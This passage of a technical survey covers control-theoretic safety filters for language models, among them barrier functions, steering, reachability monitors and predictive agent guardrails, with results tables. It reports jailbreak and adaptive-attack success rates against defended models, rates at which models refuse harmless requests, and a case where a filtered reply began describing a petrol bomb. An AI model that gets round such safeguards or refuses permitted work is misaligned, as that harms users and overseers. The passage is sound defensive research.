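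Steering worked less well on unfamiliar material, which shows how much it depends on the probes. The task was to make models continue English text in Spanish, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that the result was Spanish. On familiar material, the average probability was 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. On computer code, it fell to 0.89 for Llama, 0.93 for Mistral and 0.29 for Gemma, which often wrote in other Romance languages, such as French or Portuguese.

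The guarantee extends to the text only if each probe is correct at every activation the model can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso say rarely holds in practice. They also found that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted trait, and they recommend it more for prevention than for repair. This is a serious limit for safety work, where the prompt often causes the problem.

### CBF-LLM: filtering candidate tokens

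Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply the barrier condition to tokens. Their longer version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), sets the probability of a token $z$ to zero unless

$$h(\text{text} + z) \ge \gamma\, h(\text{text}), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \alpha ,$$

and rescales the remaining probabilities. They prove that no other distribution over the permitted tokens has a smaller KL divergence from the model's own.

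Suppose the text so far scores 0.4 and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the next score must be at least 0.2. Three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and would bring the score to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The filter blocks the first, even though the text would still count as safe with it, and raises the others to 75% and 25%. It would allow all three tokens if $\gamma$ were 0 and only the last if $\gamma$ were 1.

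Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on positive sentiment, not harm. They chose 50 Reddit posts that a sentiment classifier rated positive, but whose first five tokens Llama 3 8B continued into text that the classifier did not rate positive. The model then wrote up to 30 tokens from each five-token opening, with the filter using the same classifier as its score. GPT-5-mini rated the resulting texts from 0 to 1.

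| Setting | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

At $\gamma = 0$, the filter is an ordinary block list that only checks whether the new score is negative. (The paper calls $\gamma = 1$ the block list, which does not fit its formula.) At intermediate settings, the barrier condition also limits how far the score can fall in one step, but the results were almost the same. With 50 prompts, the small differences may be due to chance. Only $\gamma = 1$, which never lets the score fall, made the text much more positive, and one of its outputs ended in a string of hashtags. The experiment shows that filtering tokens works, but gives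 little reason to prefer a barrier to a block list.

The guarantee is unusually solid because it applies to the actual tokens and doesn't assume continuous time or a smooth classifier. It holds as long as the first score is positive and at least one token passes. But it covers only the classifier's score, and this classifier was built for complete texts. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might block halfway through.

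They therefore also tested a version that checks three tokens at a time. With two candidate continuations per check, none of its texts were non-positive, compared with 30% when the program simply kept the better of two candidates. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts. A further weakness is that local signals give little guidance on how to repair unsafe text when adversarial prompts keep drawing the model back to it. *RBCBF*, a later method, addresses this by adding up risk over the whole text so far to decide how far back to go before correcting.

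### Steering through one prefix token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, ask whether a very limited control input could be enough. They put one extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller change its activation freely as the text passes through the layers. The controller affects the other tokens only through their attention to this one. A toxicity classifier takes as input the last token's activation, which the model uses to predict the next word.

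This makes the control indirect. The prefix affects how fast the last token moves but not where it is, much as an accelerator pedal changes a car's speed before its position. The ordinary barrier condition contains no input to adjust, so Silvestre and colleagues use a second-order version. They define

$$h_1 = \dot h + \alpha h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change without control, and apply a barrier condition to $h_1$ as well. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and $\alpha = 1$. If the margin is falling at a rate of 0.1, $h_1$ is 0.1 and the guarantee applies. If it is falling at 0.3, $h_1$ is −0.1 and the guarantee doesn't apply, although the text still counts as safe. A prompt can therefore start outside the guarantee because it is heading towards the boundary too quickly.

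By the theorem, a safe input exists for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, provided the classifier is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on or outside the boundary of the safe region. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe the technical assumptions as mild in their survey, which shares all three authors. The assumptions about the classifier are mild, but those about the model are not, because they require continuous depth and an input of unlimited magnitude. Real networks have a fixed number of layers, and a very large activation in the first position could disrupt the text in ways the toxicity score doesn't measure.

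Silvestre and colleagues show that, in this idealised model, one token gives enough influence to keep the score within its limit. They don't show how much influence a realistic input would have. They ran no experiments and leave the design of the controller to others.

### Keeping a set distance from the boundary

A barrier function allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error is enough to cross it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, published in October, keep the prefix token but use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that becomes infinite at a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ inside the boundary:

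$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.41 at a margin of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101. The filter also has a target margin $h_c$, and requires the penalty to fall towards its value there:

$$\dot V \le -\beta\,\big(V(h) - V(h_c)\big) .$$

With the paper's settings, $\beta = 2$ and $h_c = 0.3$, a state at margin 0.2 must move away from the boundary at a rate of at least 0.115, whereas an ordinary barrier with a rate of 1 would let it approach at up to 0.2. At a margin of 0.4, the new filter also lets the margin shrink, at up to 0.28. Singh and colleagues prove that the margin never falls below $h_c$ or its starting value, whichever is smaller. The proof again assumes that the prompt does not start out heading towards the boundary too fast.

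The extra room lets the filter tolerate disturbances that enter through the prefix token. The paper's limit on their size is the largest recovery rate the filter requires, about 0.117 with these settings, divided by the greatest effect that a unit of input can have on $h_1$. Below that limit, the margin stays above $\varepsilon$, though not necessarily above $h_c$. The result does not cover disturbances that affect the last token directly.

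The simulation had two tokens moving on a circle and one attention head. The table compares the new filter with the ordinary barrier filter, using 150 runs without a disturbance and 40 at each disturbance level.

| | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the boundary, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed, disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
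| Runs that crossed, disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Typical size of the input | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The filter kept a much larger distance, but its input was 56 times as large, so its input energy was about 3,000 times as high. That would be a large departure from the base model, and the toy system produces no text, so it can't show any loss of text quality. Also, 1.3% of the undisturbed runs came closer than $\varepsilon$, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the finite time steps caused this, because the filter has to react very quickly near $\varepsilon$.

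The paper states that "no claim about practical LLM safety is made". It also clarifies that the earlier theorem holds for "almost every" choice of weights at each state separately, so the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. The operator of a particular model would therefore have to check its weights over the whole region that the activations might visit.

### Learning several boundaries at once

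A single score may not capture several kinds of harm. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) therefore learn a *safety polytope* (SaP), a region with several flat sides. A small network first converts the activation into features $z$. A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), states that a text counts as safe only if $\varphi_k^\top z \le \xi_k$ for every side $k$. During training, safe examples have to satisfy all these inequalities and unsafe ones have to violate at least one. Although the examples are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", different sides came to detect different kinds of harm.

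When an activation lies outside the polytope, SaP uses a few steps of gradient descent to look for the nearest one inside. On Llama2-7B, the polytope classified 91% of test examples correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary neural classifier of the same size. The polytope's flat sides make the boundary easier to interpret but reduce accuracy somewhat.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace the flat sides with neural networks and the search with a formula. Their method, BarrierSteer, usually trains four barriers $b_k$ on the activations of one layer and merges them into a single score:

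$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa\, b_k(x)} .$$

The merged barrier $B$ is a smooth approximation of the smallest barrier value and never exceeds it. With $\kappa = 10$, for example, barriers at 0.3 and 0.1 merge to 0.087. If $B$ is positive, every barrier is satisfied. However, $B$ can also be negative when every barrier is satisfied, as when two barriers at 0.05 merge to −0.019 with the same $\kappa$. The gap between $B$ and the minimum is at most $\ln K/\kappa$ for $K$ barriers, or 0.026 for 14 barriers at $\kappa = 100$.

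The program estimates the velocity by subtracting the previous token's activation from the current one. It intervenes only when the current score is negative, so unlike a standard barrier filter, it doesn't slow the approach to the boundary. Suppose the score falls from 0.3 to −0.2 between two tokens, the gradient has length 1 and the barrier is nearly flat. The default rate of 0.01 requires a velocity of at least +0.002, so the program replaces the current activation with one that scores 0.302, which is 0.002 above the previous token's score. If the score instead rises from −0.4 to −0.2, the condition already holds, so the program changes nothing even though the activation is still on the unsafe side.

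The theorem behind BarrierSteer guarantees that each correction shrinks a violation to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size. At the default rate, this is a reduction of only about 1%, and the second case above does not achieve even that. The theorem assumes that the move starts from the current activation, but the program starts it from the previous one. Tran and colleagues present their dynamics as a local approximation, which here is too loose for the theorem to describe the program exactly.

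### BarrierSteer under attack

Tran and colleagues tested four chat models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and standard methods for rewording them to get past a model's refusals. They trained the barriers on 320 kinds of harmful behaviour and tested them on 80 others. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, first averaged over nine standard methods, then for an adaptive attack that adjusts its prompts to the defended model.

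| Model | Standard: no steering | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no steering | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

The training data included all nine standard attack methods, so those columns cover new requests but not new kinds of attack. The adaptive attack is a more informative test because it was not used in training. BarrierSteer helped against it on every model, but on Gemma more than half of these attacks still succeeded, and results varied widely between runs. On Llama2-7B, adding safety reminders to the prompt worked equally well against the adaptive attack (2% succeeded), but it raised the share of harmless requests refused from 42% to 68%.

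BarrierSteer raised such mistaken refusals by at most 4 percentage points and lowered MMLU scores by less than 2. The exception was mathematics on Qwen2-1.5B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 25% to 13%. SaP and two fixed-direction methods caused almost the same drop, as did BarrierSteer at a tenth of the default rate. The cause may therefore be something the methods share, such as intervening at layer 20, rather than the strength of the barrier.

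The rate behaved as in the one-number example for states outside the safe set. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut successful adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but also raised mistaken refusals from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. Even at a rate of 0.001, standard attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Most of the protection against them seems to come from stopping the safety score from falling rather than from pushing it back up.

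On Qwen2-1.5B, the formula makes BarrierSteer's corrections 58 to 79 times faster than those of SaP, its closest rival. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 for SaP with one search step and 191 with a hundred. These times cover only the tokens that triggered a correction.

Merging also worked when the barriers had separate training data. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 risk categories in another data set, WildGuardMix. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.8% of the test prompts without steering, an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged. The rate was 2.9% with flat boundaries instead of neural ones, so the curved shape helped. In a separate test, using the learned barrier only to decide when to add a fixed vector was much less effective than BarrierSteer, which suggests that the correction's direction matters as well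 as its timing.

One classifier both labelled the training responses and judged the results, so its systematic errors would not show up in these figures. Every token in an unsafe response was labelled unsafe, even a polite opening. These coarse labels may help the barrier react early, but they can also train it to treat harmless phrases as dangerous. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers and are not "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

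### Using the theorems on a real model

A designer can still use the conditions in these theorems as checks while the model runs. A program can compute the starting margin and its rate of change from the prompt, at least in the model that Singh and colleagues use. It could then send any prompt that fails the conditions to another safeguard, since the filter's guarantee doesn't cover it.

The gradient also needs monitoring, because the smaller it is, the larger the push required. Raising the score by 0.1 takes a push of 0.1 where the gradient has length 1, but a push of 10 where it has length 0.01. Any practical system has to cap the push. Once the required push exceeds the cap, the guarantee no longer holds and the program needs a fallback, such as ending the reply.

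The theorems also help to set the margin. Singh and colleagues consider a filter that replaces a non-smooth classifier with a smooth copy. If the two never differ by more than 0.04 and the filter keeps the copy's margin at 0.1, the original classifier's margin is at least 0.06. The same arithmetic would cover the gap between a classifier and real harm if that gap had a known upper limit. An accuracy of 91% doesn't provide one, because the classifier can be completely wrong about the remaining 9%, and no margin corrects those errors.

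## Predicting unsafe endings before they happen

Predictive methods evaluate each state by where it leads. The filters in the previous section use a text's present score and, in some cases, how fast that score is falling, so they can act too late when harm is several steps away. A car may be 20 metres from a wall and already unable to turn in time. Similarly, a reply may contain nothing offensive so far, even though an insult has become the most likely way to finish the sentence.

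### The smallest margin still to come

Let $\ell(z)$ be the safety margin of a state $z$, positive when the state is safe and zero or negative when it counts as a failure. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin between now and the final step $K$, provided the controller does the best it can:

$$V(z,k) = \max_{\text{inputs}}\ \min_{k \le j \le K} \ell(z_j).$$

The value functions in earlier sections add up costs or average over endings. This one keeps only the worst moment, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one failure. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) gives the rule for computing it backwards from the last step, where $V = \ell$. Without disturbances, the rule is

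$$V(z,k) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{u} V\big(f(z,u),\,k+1\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(z,u)$ is the next state under the input $u$. The states with $V \le 0$ form the *backward reachable tube*. By the standard definition, which *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) also uses, a process in the tube will fail even under the best allowed control.

Suppose a five-step run would have margins of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.25 without intervention. Between steps, a controller can raise the margin by up to 0.1, and each increase carries over to all later steps.

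| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present margin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Value with the best control from here on | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Value if nobody intervenes | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At step 2, three pushes remain, which can raise the final margin to 0.05. At step 3, only two remain and the best possible final margin is −0.05, so failure is unavoidable even though the margin is still 0.3. If a barrier condition lets the margin halve at each step, the first move to violate it is the drop from 0.3 to 0.1, which comes after failure has become unavoidable.

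The last row is negative from the start because it doesn't account for the controller. A negative value there means that intervention is needed, not that it would be useless.

### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal apply this idea to language models in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). The exact state of a reply includes stored results for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. Their method, BRT-Align, uses only the latest token's activation at layer 20, which has a fixed length. They also assume *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so that each state has only one successor.

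The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A small network learns to predict the value from the activation. In the version trained by reinforcement learning (RL), its target is

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99 ,$$

with $V = \ell$ at the last token. If $\gamma$ were 1, this would be exactly the smallest future margin. A smaller $\gamma$ helps training to converge but makes distant failures fade. If every margin before the failure is 0.3 and the failing one is −0.25, the value is negative up to 60 tokens ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only up to five tokens ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$.

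The simpler "sample" version labels every token of a reply with the margin of the finished text, so it can miss a reply that is offensive halfway through but that the classifier accepts as a whole.

During generation, a filter leaves the activation alone while $V(z_t)$ is above a threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise, it tries random pushes of length at most $R$ and applies the one with the highest predicted value. This rule selects the safest push it finds, even if a shorter one would be enough, although Karnik and Bansal describe the change as minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B, they chose a radius of 100, although the longest activation they measured had a length of 80.

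The paper defines its tube as the states from which harm follows whatever the controller does, but the network learns the value of each state when nobody intervenes. "Inevitable" therefore means that harm follows if nobody acts, as in the last row of the toy table. This is a sensible basis for an alarm, since steering could not prevent harm from inside the true tube. However, the filter also chooses each push as if no more would follow.

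Greedy decoding is another limitation, because most services draw tokens at random. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found that four models gave no harmful replies under greedy decoding, yet assigned harmful continuations a probability of 0.004 to 0.211.

### How well BRT-Align detects offensive replies

Karnik and Bansal trained BRT-Align on prompts from BeaverTails, a collection covering 14 kinds of harm. They tested it on other BeaverTails prompts and on two collections not used in training, RealToxicityPrompts and UltraSafety. They compared it with SaP, the safety polytope from the previous section, and with RE-Control, which Lingkai Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024. RE-Control trains a value network to predict the reward at the end of a reply, then uses gradient ascent to adjust the activations so that the predicted reward rises.

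The table shows how the monitors classified replies from Llama2-7b.

| Monitor | Offensive replies flagged | Inoffensive replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, sample version | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| BRT-Align, RL version | 98.5% | 75.0% |

SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control flagged almost nothing, so neither was useful as an alarm here. SaP did far better on the same model in its developers' own test, but that test used different labels, so the change of task may explain some of its failure.

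Even BRT-Align's alarms would often be false, because most replies are harmless. Llama2-7b's replies to BeaverTails prompts were offensive 14% of the time. At that rate, about 61% of the RL version's alarms would be false, as would about half of the sample version's. Some of the RL version's false alarms may be justified, since the test counts a reply as offensive only if the finished text is offensive.

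The paper's results give the average position of the first correct alarm, counted in tokens from the start of the reply. Across the five models, this average was between 7 and 12 for the RL version and between 10 and 29 for the sample version. The paper's claim that the RL version warns 7 to 10 tokens in advance is based on these positions, not on the distance between the alarm and the offensive words. In one example from the paper, the alarm comes several words before an insult. But an early average position alone is weak evidence of advance warning, because a monitor that flagged everything would have the earliest alarms.

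Other work confirms that much of the evidence appears early. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers that saw only the first 30% of a reply reached 85 to 95% of their full-reply score on a measure that combines precision and recall. *ForeSight* (2026) tries to predict the outcome from the activations after the first token. *AERIC* (2026) uses activations that the model already computes, which avoids running a separate safety model repeatedly as the text grows.

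### How well BRT-Align repairs them

The next table covers only prompts that led the unsteered model to write something offensive. It gives the share of replies that became inoffensive, the similarity in meaning between prompt and reply (which the paper calls coherence), and the average time per reply.

| Model | Repaired: SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, sample | BRT-Align, RL | Coherence: SaP | BRT-Align, RL | Seconds: SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, RL |
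|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 71% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 67% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 29% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 61% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

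The RL version repaired the most replies on every model except Qwen2-1.5B, where the two versions tied. BRT-Align was also faster than both rivals because it samples pushes and needs no gradients. RE-Control repaired 48% of Llama2-7b's offensive replies even though it had detected almost none of them. A value function can evidently be wrong about the level of danger and still provide a useful direction.

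Some loss of coherence is expected, because an inoffensive reply has less in common with an offensive prompt than an offensive reply does. But some repaired texts make no sense. One steered reply from Llama2-7b includes a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

Steering may also make some harmless replies offensive. In a test on all prompts, the RL version raised the share of safe replies from 90.1% to 95.9% on Llama2-7b, but only from 98.1% to 98.3% on gpt-oss-20b. If it had repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive replies and left all other replies unchanged, the share would have been about 99.4%. The shortfall could be a sign of this damage, although the two tests averaged results differently and the test on all prompts used a single training run.

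A more basic limit is that the classifier detects offensive language, and dangerous instructions can be polite. UltraSafety consists of requests for harmful instructions, yet the classifier rated at least 96% of each unsteered model's replies as safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that other kinds of harm need other classifiers and that they did not test adversaries who adapt to the defence.

### Guardrails that judge consequences

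For an *agent*, a model that acts through software or machines, the effect of an output may matter much more than its wording. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025; 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) therefore defines the margin by conditions in the outside world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget.

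Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with one billion parameters that learns the value of each possible action by trial and error in a simulator:

$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(s'),\, V(z')\} .$$

Here $s'$ is the state of the world after the action $a$, and $z'$ is the guardrail's internal representation of that state. If $Q$ is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$. Unlike BRT-Align's value, $Q$ assumes that the guardrail will keep making the best choices it can. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

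In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, a model read a text description of the scene and chose left, right or straight on. The table shows the results when each system did all the steering.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact data on the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
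| Same model, trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general models had no training for this task, and newer ones would probably do better. The comparison with the third row is more informative because it isolates the benefit of learning from consequences.

ReGuard's monitor overestimated how often recovery was possible. It rejected only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it caught only 56% of those from which its fallback later failed.

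Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models. They compared it with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which they trained to detect whether the next action would cause a failure. That monitor had the lowest failure rate only because it halted the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car at speed cannot do, and it did not help the models reach the goal more often. Adding a recovery policy that on its own had succeeded in 81.9% of runs barely helped, because the monitor detected the danger too late for the car to turn. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

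In the e-commerce test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. Removing a cheap item early could make success impossible. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, while the unprotected Llama models succeeded with four or five. With so few carts, this is weak evidence of a difference.

The driver-assistance test used a language model as a stand-in for a human driver, and ReGuard could only give advice. When it gave advice only at risky moments, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, though it still intervened at 62% of steps. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so this test measured only its ability to persuade the driver. In one example, it wrote its advice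 in capitals and stressed the danger. Training on outcomes alone does not penalise exaggerated warnings, which could be a problem with real drivers.

### Blocking tokens that make a safe ending unlikely

Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, uses predictions of safety to choose tokens and does not assume greedy decoding. The value of a partial reply is the probability that it will end safely if the base model continues alone. The program draws a token from the base model and accepts it if the value of the extended text is at least $c$. If not, it draws up to 39 more and accepts the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the drawn token that gives the highest value.

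With exact values and at least one acceptable token at every step, the reply always has a chance of at least $c$ of ending safely. The filter also never makes a prompt less safe on average. But its main purpose is to limit *false interventions*, which are changes to replies that would have ended safely anyway. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe ending}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} .$$

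The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, at each step of the reply. Among replies that end safely, these odds do not rise or fall on average. Ville's inequality therefore limits the fraction of these replies in which the odds ever exceed a high level.

For $c = 0.3$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 4.8%. For $p = 0.5$ it is 43%, and once $c$ exceeds $p$ it is above 100% and therefore uninformative. So the filter is guaranteed to leave most safe replies alone only on prompts that the base model already handles well.

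Learned values are inexact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose $c$ from data. They collect safe replies, record the lowest estimated value in each, and raise $c$ until the allowed share of these minimums falls below it. With 860 safe replies and a limit of 5%, at most 42 minimums may fall below $c$. The limit then holds on average for any estimator, however inaccurate, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. The guarantee covers only false interventions, not how many unsafe replies the filter will prevent.

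The table shows results for Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of replies were harmless.

| Limit on false interventions | Harmless | Helpful | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 57 |
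| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 45 |

At the 5% limit, the filter changed 17% of replies without making the model safer. Few of the changed replies can have been safe, so the filter must have found most of the unsafe ones but failed to repair them. Safety improved substantially only at limits of 25% or more. Helpfulness fell partly because the judge counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful.

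Across the three data sets, the filtered replies stayed closer to the base model's than those of rival methods. In one comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, 93.5% of the filter's replies were harmless, against 79.5% for Controlled Decoding, but Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest of its tested settings. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results, and it agreed with people on 91% of 280 examples.

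### When the forecast is wrong

Einbinder and colleagues' value estimator separated safe from unsafe replies well, but its predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.5 does not ensure a 50% chance of a safe ending. Random errors did little damage. Even with noise twice as large as the normal variation in the estimates, between 87.5% and 94.5% of replies were harmless. The test did not include errors that an attacker looks for, so this result may not apply to them.

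The filter can also make a reply less safe, since a token may look safe on average and still lead to a bad ending. When a user asked how to make a petrol bomb, the unsteered model declined and suggested safer topics. The filtered reply began with the same disclaimer, then started to describe the device.

Both the estimates and the calibration become less reliable on new kinds of prompts. BRT-Align continued to work on two unfamiliar collections, but the same classifier defined what counted as offensive. A limit on false interventions that holds for ordinary questions may fail when users ask about medicine or security, so an operator would have to recalibrate with replies to the new questions.

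Forecasts for agents have further weaknesses. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) used language models instead of a trained value function to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. When these forecasts could block actions in digital office tasks, all four agents followed safety rules better. GPT-5.6-Terra's compliance score, for example, rose from 72.5 to 78.3, but its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three agents.

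Blocking raised token use to 6.3 times the original level in the office tasks and 3.2 times in the household ones. Predictions further ahead were also less reliable. Some of the safety gain remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains.

A small trained predictor can avoid much of the extra computation. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that tracks risk across a series of actions, each of which may look harmless alone. They report that each check takes 25 milliseconds on average.

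### Refusing or recovering

Recovery requires a safe alternative as well as a reliable alarm, which is all that refusal needs, and the results above suggest that finding the alternative is often harder. In a conversation, a program can nearly always stop, and a short refusal is easier to check than a reply produced after a filter has altered the model's activations or tokens. This favours refusal when the possible harm is serious, as with instructions for a weapon.

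False alarms are one reason to steer replies rather than stop them. If a service halted every reply that BRT-Align's RL version flagged on Llama2-7b, it would cut off a quarter of the inoffensive ones. A steering filter would change those replies but still give an answer. Stopping can also be the wrong response to a person in distress. When a prompt described someone considering self-harm, BRT-Align turned a dangerous reply from Qwen2-1.5B into a question about the person's reasons.

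A compromise is to have the agent revise its plan. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guardrail called TRIAD explains what is wrong with a plan so the agent can drop the harmful part and continue with the legitimate task. Attacks on the protected agents succeeded 10.4% of the time on average across two benchmarks. Revising the plan takes time, and the approach depends on the agent using the feedback correctly.

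Recovery matters most when the world keeps changing after the agent stops. The alarm must then come early enough for the available fallback to work, which is why Pandya and colleagues train the two together. Even where the agent can stop, the designer has to establish in advance which states are safe to stop in, because stopping halfway through a bank transfer, for example, may not be safe.

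## Deciding at which steps to act

Early corrections can have large effects, but they rely on poor predictions of the finished output. Predictions improve at later steps, when much of the output is hard to change. For linear processes, control theory gives an exact measure of what is lost by acting at one time instead of another.

### How the price of a push depends on its timing

The rank test described earlier shows whether an input can reach a target, but not how much energy this takes. The *controllability Gramian* gives the energy by adding up how strongly a push at each step affects the final state. In the example of two rooms with one heater, warming only the second room by 1 degree in two steps takes an energy of $10^2 + 9^2 = 181$. With a third step, the least energy falls to 50, because the heat has more time to pass through the wall.

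For a state that is a single number, the calculation is short. Let

$$dx = (a x + u)\,dt, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

By the end of the run, the process has multiplied a push at time $t$ by $e^{a(1-t)}$. The cheapest way to move the endpoint by a distance $d$ is to push in proportion to this factor:

$$u(t) = \frac{d\,e^{a(1-t)}}{W}, \qquad \text{energy} = \frac{d^2}{W}, \qquad W = \int_0^1 e^{2a(1-t)}\,dt = \frac{e^{2a}-1}{2a} .$$

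Here $W$ is the Gramian. The table gives the energy as a multiple of $d^2$.

| | Differences grow (a = 1) | Differences persist (a = 0) | Differences shrink (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 0.31 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| First push compared with the last | 2.7 times as large | Equal | 0.37 times as large |
| Constant push | 0.34 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Best plan using only the first half | 0.43 | 2.00 | 8.60 |
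| Best plan using only the second half | 1.16 | 2.00 | 3.16 |

Acting early therefore makes sense only where the process amplifies differences, because where it shrinks them, an early push mostly fades before the end. The shape of the schedule matters much less than covering the right part of the run. A constant push needs only 8% more energy than the best plan, whereas not pushing during the better half of the run nearly quadruples the energy needed.

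### When an image settles on its content

A real sampler can shrink differences at one stage and amplify them at another. In the toy data set with outcomes +1 and −1, let $t$ be the share of noise in the mixture. A state close to the dividing line at zero moves away from it at a rate of

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{1-t}{t^2} - 1\right)$$

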